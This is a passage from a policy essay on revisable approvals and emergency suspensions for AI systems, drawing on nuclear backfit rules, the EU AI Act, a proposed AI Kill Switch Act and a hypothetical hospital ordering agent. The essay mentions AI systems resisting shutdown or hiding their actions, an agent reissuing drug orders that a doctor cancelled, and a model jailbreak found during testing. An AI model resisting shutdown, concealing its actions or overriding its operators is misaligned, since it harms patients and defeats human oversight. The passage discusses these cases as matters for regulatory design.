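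On the first day the regulator puts the chance at 25%, so it should suspend the agent. After a week of tests it lowers the estimate to 5%. The expected harm falls to $100,000 a day, and the regulator should let the hospitals use the agent again. An order with no end date allows officials to suspend the agent and never redo the calculation. A 14-day limit, which they could extend only by recording new findings, would let them act on weak evidence without keeping the restriction in place on that evidence alone.

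A short hearing within about a week of a suspension order, before an official who did not issue it, would protect a company that the government would rather ignore. Anthropic's technical staff met officials three days after the letter, and the two sides settled the matter faster than most courts would have. That speed is a fair argument for informal talks, but the talks depended on the government's willingness to meet, and customers had no part in them. The hearing on the hospital agent could be limited to the disputed report and whether a milder restriction would be enough, such as letting the agent suggest orders but not place them.

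**Published conditions for release.** The nearest thing to a public condition in June was a post on X in which Sacks wrote that the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the weakness, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. By the end of the month, Anthropic had also promised to cooperate on protocols for models it had not yet released. It may have done so willingly, since it had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years. But a company whose main product is switched off is in no position to refuse, and officials could use the next emergency to obtain something unrelated to the danger. If they publish the conditions with the order, they will find it harder to add more later.

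### Whether the AI Kill Switch Act would help

A bill in Congress would replace part of this improvised process. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order restrictions after a "covered incident". Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had signed the letter to Lutnick, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. The Office of Congressman Ted W. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents it partly as a response to the Fable case, in which the government had to "awkwardly use an export law".

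| Requirement | Letter to Anthropic | Suspension of Cruise | H.R. 9917 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written grounds | Legal powers but no reasons | Grounds from published rules | Report to Congress, but no duty to give the company reasons |
| Narrow scope | Every foreign national | Driverless permits only | Action must be proportionate |
| Time limit | None | None | None |
| Prompt hearing | Informal meetings | Company could demand one | Decision within five days of a petition, then court review |
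| Published conditions for release | None | Steps given to the company | None |

The bill would clearly improve on the June letter by requiring the secretary to match the order to the danger and by letting a company take its case directly to the D.C. Circuit. The bill also contains no exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act, so a court could presumably set aside an arbitrary order.

The appeal inside the department is weak. The company must petition within 48 hours, possibly before it knows the reasons for the order. The order stays in force meanwhile, and the department can reject the petition by not answering for five days. A customer such as Legion has no right to petition. A company that disobeys could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, so few would risk disobeying while they wait for the court to rule.

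A larger problem is that the bill would probably not have covered the Fable case. The secretary could act only after a listed incident had occurred outside testing. These incidents include a system resisting shutdown, hiding what it is doing or pursuing a goal that nobody intended, as well as unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage. Researchers who get past a safeguard during tests have not caused any of these. The government would still have needed the export law, which has much weaker protections and which the bill leaves in place.

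The same definitions could apply broadly in a hospital. They count a system as out of control if it pursues an unintended goal, for example by acting against its operator's instructions in a "high-stakes context". An agent that reissues a drug order after a doctor has cancelled it might qualify even if no patient were hurt, although its developer would argue that a software fault is not a goal. The bill would probably not cover the hospital developer anyway, because it applies only to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop.

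The drafters could fix the main gap with language already in the bill. Its section on technical standards refers to measures for "a credible risk" of an incident. If the emergency power used the same test, the secretary could act before anyone was hurt. Orders based on such uncertain evidence would need an expiry date, which the bill now lacks. Congress would also have to require the government to use this power instead of export control where both applied, or officials could still choose the less demanding law.

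## Writing approvals that can be revised later

A regulator will need fewer emergency orders if it explains in each approval how the approval can change. The hospital developer spent $40 million without knowing when the regulator could demand a retrofit. If it had known the terms beforehand, it could have tested more carefully, included the cost in its price or decided not to launch. Clear terms also weaken later legal claims. Monsanto, for example, had a weaker claim over the data it submitted after the confidentiality rules changed.

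### Expiry dates

An expiry date on an approval makes the holder show again that its product is safe, so the regulator does not have to prove that the product has become dangerous. Under the EU AI Act, certificates from outside assessors last at most five years for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and four years for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. To extend a certificate, the developer needs a new assessment. An assessor can also restrict or withdraw a certificate early if the system stops meeting the requirements and the developer does not correct it in time.

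These periods are too long to help much with AI. The developer will retire the current version of the hospital agent when it is only two years old, so a five-year certificate would never come up for renewal. Most developers of hiring software assess their own systems and have no certificate that could expire. Shorter terms would mean more renewals for assessors to handle, and a shortage of assessors has already delayed the EU's medical-device deadlines. In the United States, a slow agency can also extend a licence unintentionally, because a timely renewal application keeps the old licence in force until the agency decides.

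Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed in July to extend the maximum term of reactor manufacturing licences from 15 years to 40, and to double the renewal period for operating licences to 40 years. Long terms suit power plants, which take decades to repay their investors, but the NRC would then have to rely more on its authority to require retrofits.

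The NRC (2025) also proposed conditional expiry dates for some of its own regulations. These dates have the opposite effect from an expiry date on an approval, because if nobody acts, the safety requirement lapses and the licence continues.

### Scheduled reviews

A scheduled review leaves the approval in force while the regulator checks whether it is still justified. It works best if somebody has produced new evidence since the approval. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, used the term "planned adaptation" for programmes that both seek new knowledge and revise their rules in response. They surveyed US health, safety and environmental regulation and found few examples.

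Air-quality standards show that such reviews can work, but that a review date achieves little if nobody can enforce it. US law requires the EPA to review its main standards every five years. When the agency first limited fine particles in 1997, industry disputed the studies behind the limit. Congress paid for more research, and an independent team reanalysed the most important studies and largely confirmed them. In 2006 the agency cut the daily limit from 65 to 35 micrograms per cubic metre. But it left its 1978 limit for lead unchanged for 30 years, until a lawsuit forced a review, and then made it ten times stricter.

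California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, does not require developers to get approval, but its coverage is reviewed every year. By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions that determine whom the law covers, which depend on computing power and revenue. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had advised legislators to provide for replacing such measures as well as changing the numbers. That is good advice, because a threshold based on training does not count the computing power a model uses when it runs.

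The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature has to make them. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) see the law mainly as a way to generate evidence for future policy. For example, the law requires developers to report serious safety incidents and large developers to review their own safety plans every year. This resembles planned adaptation, but the first recommendations are not due until January, so it is too early to know whether legislators will act on them.

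The EU AI Act also schedules reviews, including a yearly review of its lists of high-risk and prohibited uses. In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, Schrepel (2025) examined eight EU digital laws and found that only the European Commission can start a revision of any of them. He objects that the Commission can review the AI Act and then do nothing. He would let national authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups trigger a review when the evidence crosses a set threshold.

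### Conditions and staged permission

A condition requires the holder of an approval to do something to keep it, such as report errors or complete a study. The regulator needs to decide in advance what happens if the study's results are poor. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, on condition that its maker complete another trial. The results, published in 2019, showed no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until April 2023 while the company fought its withdrawal.

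A staged approval gives its holder more freedom as evidence accumulates. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026), a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, physicians review the AI's decisions after it makes them, and from then on they check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

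Utah's approach limits the harm from early mistakes and sets out how the company can earn more independence. It has not run long enough to show whether it works, and a few hundred patients are too few to reveal a rare fault. If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 3%, or about 0.6% if they find none in the first 500.

The hospital agent reissued cancelled orders in only 0.3% of the tests in which the regulator interrupted the network. Even if the network had failed during each of 500 trial orders, the trial would have had a 22% chance of showing no error. If the network had worked normally throughout, a trial of any length would have missed the fault. Each stage should therefore include tests under unusual conditions.

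### Evidence that triggers a review

A regulator can also name the evidence that will reopen an approval. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany proposes that legislators enact such triggers now, along with requirements that tighten as models become more capable. Skladany argues that this would give developers stability because they would know in advance how the rules would change.

Legislators have tried only simple versions of this, such as the AI Act's computing threshold for general-purpose models. Several AI companies have promised to add particular safeguards if their models reach certain capabilities. Skladany points out that companies face no penalties for breaking these promises and that each company decides for itself which safeguards are sufficient.

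Triggers can fail if the developer controls the evidence. If the regulator will reopen the hospital approval when the agent makes more than one serious error in 10,000 orders, the developer might blame doubtful cases on hospital staff. So the regulator should also accept reports from hospitals and outside researchers. It should measure the rate across all 300 hospitals, because a hospital that places 5,000 orders in a month would exceed the limit with a single error. Crossing the limit should start a review and not automatically suspend the agent, since the increase might be due to chance.

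### Changes approved in advance

Many useful updates to an AI system do not need a new approval if the regulator has already agreed how the developer will test them. In December 2022 Congress expressly allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. The developer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, a plan has three parts:

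1. a description of each planned change;
2. a protocol for developing, testing and releasing it;
3. an assessment of its benefits and risks.

The hospital developer's plan might have covered changes to how the agent behaves when the network fails. The protocol could require 30,000 simulated orders with network interruptions and allow the update's release only if the agent never reissued a cancelled order. Passing that test would give reasonable confidence that the error rate was below one in 10,000. The developer could then try the update in five hospitals for two weeks before installing it everywhere.

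Such a plan would have let the developer fix the fault without waiting for the regulator, but would not have forced the developer to spend $20 million on the retrofit. A plan must also be specific, because permission to "improve performance" would let the developer change almost anything. The developer should compare each update with both the previous update and the version the regulator originally approved, so that small losses of accuracy cannot add up unnoticed. The FDA has approved devices with these plans, but there is little published evidence on how the updates have affected patients.

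### The nuclear test for retrofits

It helps to agree in advance on a test for when a regulator can require a change that the developer doesn't want. American nuclear regulators, who call a retrofit a "backfit", have used such a test in various forms since 1970. Under the first version, they could require a change to a licensed plant if it would provide "substantial, additional protection" needed for public safety.

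After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission complained that this rule had not led the NRC to check systematically whether older plants needed improvement. In 1985, however, the head of an NRC reform group said the agency's staff had imposed changes that cost consumers billions of dollars and sometimes may have made plants less safe. The GAO, Congress's auditing agency, wanted a clearer definition of a backfit and a requirement that a senior official approve each one based on a written analysis.

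*Backfitting*, the current rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers new staff interpretations as well as new regulations, so officials cannot avoid it by reinterpreting an old requirement. The NRC must show that a change would substantially increase safety and that the increase justifies the direct and indirect costs. It considers factors such as the cost of shutting down the plant during the work, employees' radiation exposure and whether a more complicated plant would be harder to run safely.

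The cost test does not apply in three situations:

- the plant needs the change to comply with its licence, an existing rule or its own written commitments;
- the change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public;
- the NRC is defining or redefining how much protection is adequate.

The NRC must still explain in writing why an exception applies, though in an emergency it can act first and explain afterwards. If there are several ways to comply or provide adequate protection, the owner can usually choose among them.

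The third exception exists because of a lawsuit. In 1985 the NRC added the cost test to its rule and exempted changes necessary for adequate protection. But it said in its explanation of the rule that the exemption did not cover new interpretations of adequate protection. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, argued that the NRC could never consider cost when it required a backfit.

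In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit rejected that broad argument but still struck down the 1985 rule. It read the Atomic Energy Act as requiring the NRC to ensure adequate protection regardless of cost, and as allowing it to weigh costs only for safety improvements beyond that level. The rule would have let costs influence where the NRC set the minimum. The NRC revised the rule in 1988, and the same court upheld the new version the next year, according to ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989).

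The exceptions matter greatly in practice. After the Fukushima accident, the NRC ordered plants to prepare backup equipment. It treated this as necessary for adequate protection, so it did not have to justify the cost. Its staff also recommended filters for some reactors' emergency vents, partly because of benefits they could not express in dollars, but the commission never required the filters.

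Officials may also try to use the compliance exception to correct their own mistakes. In 2015 NRC staff told the power company Exelon that two Illinois plants did not comply with the rules, although the staff had accepted the relevant safety analysis more than a decade earlier. Exelon appealed within the agency and won in 2016 because the staff were applying a new interpretation.

The text of the backfit rule did not change between July 2024 and mid-July 2026, but the NRC has proposed changing a related rule. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to set stringent limits on when it can demand design changes during construction. The July 2026 proposal with the longer licence terms, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would stop the NRC from changing a certified reactor design merely to make reactors more alike. The NRC could still change a certified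 design on six other grounds. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 26 February 2027 as the expected date of the final rule.

An AI regulator could copy the two levels. A developer would know that it must always meet the minimum, and that the regulator has to justify the cost of anything more. But the regulator should state the minimum in the approval, because "adequate protection" is so vague that it could lead to a dispute over every retrofit.

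### A revision clause for the hospital agent

The regulator could have included the following terms when it approved the hospital agent.

> **(1)** This approval lasts two years. The developer may make the changes listed in the attached plan if they pass the plan's tests. **(2)** We will review this approval if the agent makes more than one serious error in 10,000 orders across all hospitals in any month, if an error contributes to a death or serious injury, or if a repeatable test reveals a dangerous fault we did not know about. We will also review it if other credible evidence shows that the risk to patients is substantially greater than we found. The developer must report such evidence within five working days. Anyone else may send us evidence, and we will reply within 30 days. **(3)** Before we change this approval, we will send our evidence and proposed change to the developer and every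 hospital that uses the agent. They will have 15 days to respond. **(4)** If patients face a serious danger that cannot wait, we may limit the agent at once, for example by letting it suggest orders but not place them. We will suspend it only if no milder limit would be enough. We will give our reasons and offer a hearing within seven days. The limit will end after 14 days unless we record findings, based on current evidence, that patients still need it. **(5)** The agent must not cause more serious harm than the ordering system it replaced. We will require any change needed to meet this minimum, whatever it costs. We will require other changes to the version in use only if they would substantially reduce harm over its remaining life and the reduction justifies the cost to the developer and hospitals. We will publish our calculation. The developer may propose another method that protects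 patients equally well and as quickly. It must pay for changes to the agent, unless a contract says otherwise. **(6)** The developer or a hospital may appeal within ten days to an official who took no part in the decision. That official will decide within 20 days and may pause the change in the meantime. Anyone whose evidence we reject may ask the same official to reconsider.

The tests on an interrupted network would trigger a review under the second paragraph. If the agent still causes less harm than the old ordering system, it meets the minimum, and the regulator would have to compare the retrofit's benefit with its cost. The notice period and 30 days of work would take a month and a half, leaving 10.5 months in which the safeguard would prevent $31.5 million of expected harm. That would justify the $20 million retrofit. If only five months remained after the work, the safeguard would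 prevent $15 million of expected harm, and the developer could refuse the retrofit.

The last sentence of the clause addresses a weakness in the NRC's 1986 procedure, which let plant owners appeal at every stage but did not provide for public comment. A patients' group with evidence of a fault should be able to challenge a decision to ignore it.

The clause cannot override the statute, so a procedure like the one in the knee-implant case would still apply. After the DACA case, a US regulator would also have to consider the developer's reliance, even with the warning, but its explanation could be shorter because both sides would know what the developer had been told. In the EU, the clause would make it hard for the developer to argue that a prudent business could not have foreseen a retrofit.

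### What the clause is worth to an investor

Investors could object that an approval is worth little if the regulator can revise it, and they have good reason to worry if the regulator can do so at will. Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) argues that companies will keep building nuclear plants only if nuclear policy lasts long enough to repay investors. AI products usually have less time to earn back their cost, so even a short interruption can matter.

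The clause does not let the regulator revise the approval at will. Suppose investors see a 20% chance that a serious fault will appear soon after launch. If the regulator could withdraw the approval for any reason, the investors might lose the whole $40 million, an expected loss of $8 million. If the clause instead led to a $20 million retrofit, their expected loss would be $4 million. They would still lose more if the developer could not bring the agent up to the minimum, but a developer should bear that risk.

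The nuclear industry has faced this kind of uncertainty for decades. In its guidance, the NRC calls backfitting "an inherent part of the regulatory process" but says the agency must justify each change through a formal review. This shows that a regulator can reserve the power to demand changes without leaving owners to guess how it will use that power. It does not prove that the rule made investment easier, since many other things affect the cost of a nuclear plant.

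### Risks that nobody foresaw

The opposite objection is that a regulator can write triggers only for dangers it has already imagined. The EU had this problem before it passed the AI Act. Its first draft, in 2021, sorted AI systems mainly by their intended purpose. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, legislators had to add separate rules for models that people can use for almost anything. A trigger based on the original categories probably wouldn't have covered those models.

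For this reason, the hospital clause also allows a review based on any credible evidence of a substantially greater risk. This makes the approval less predictable, but the regulator would still have to meet the same retrofit test as in any other review. The two-year term is another safeguard, because the regulator must look at the agent again even if nobody reports a problem.

The retrofit test could fail if the unforeseen danger is a small chance of an enormous disaster, because average harm is then a poor guide. For a model that could help someone carry out a major cyberattack, the regulator should set a minimum safety standard that also limits the worst outcome it will tolerate. It could then require a safeguard without proving that the average benefit exceeds the cost.
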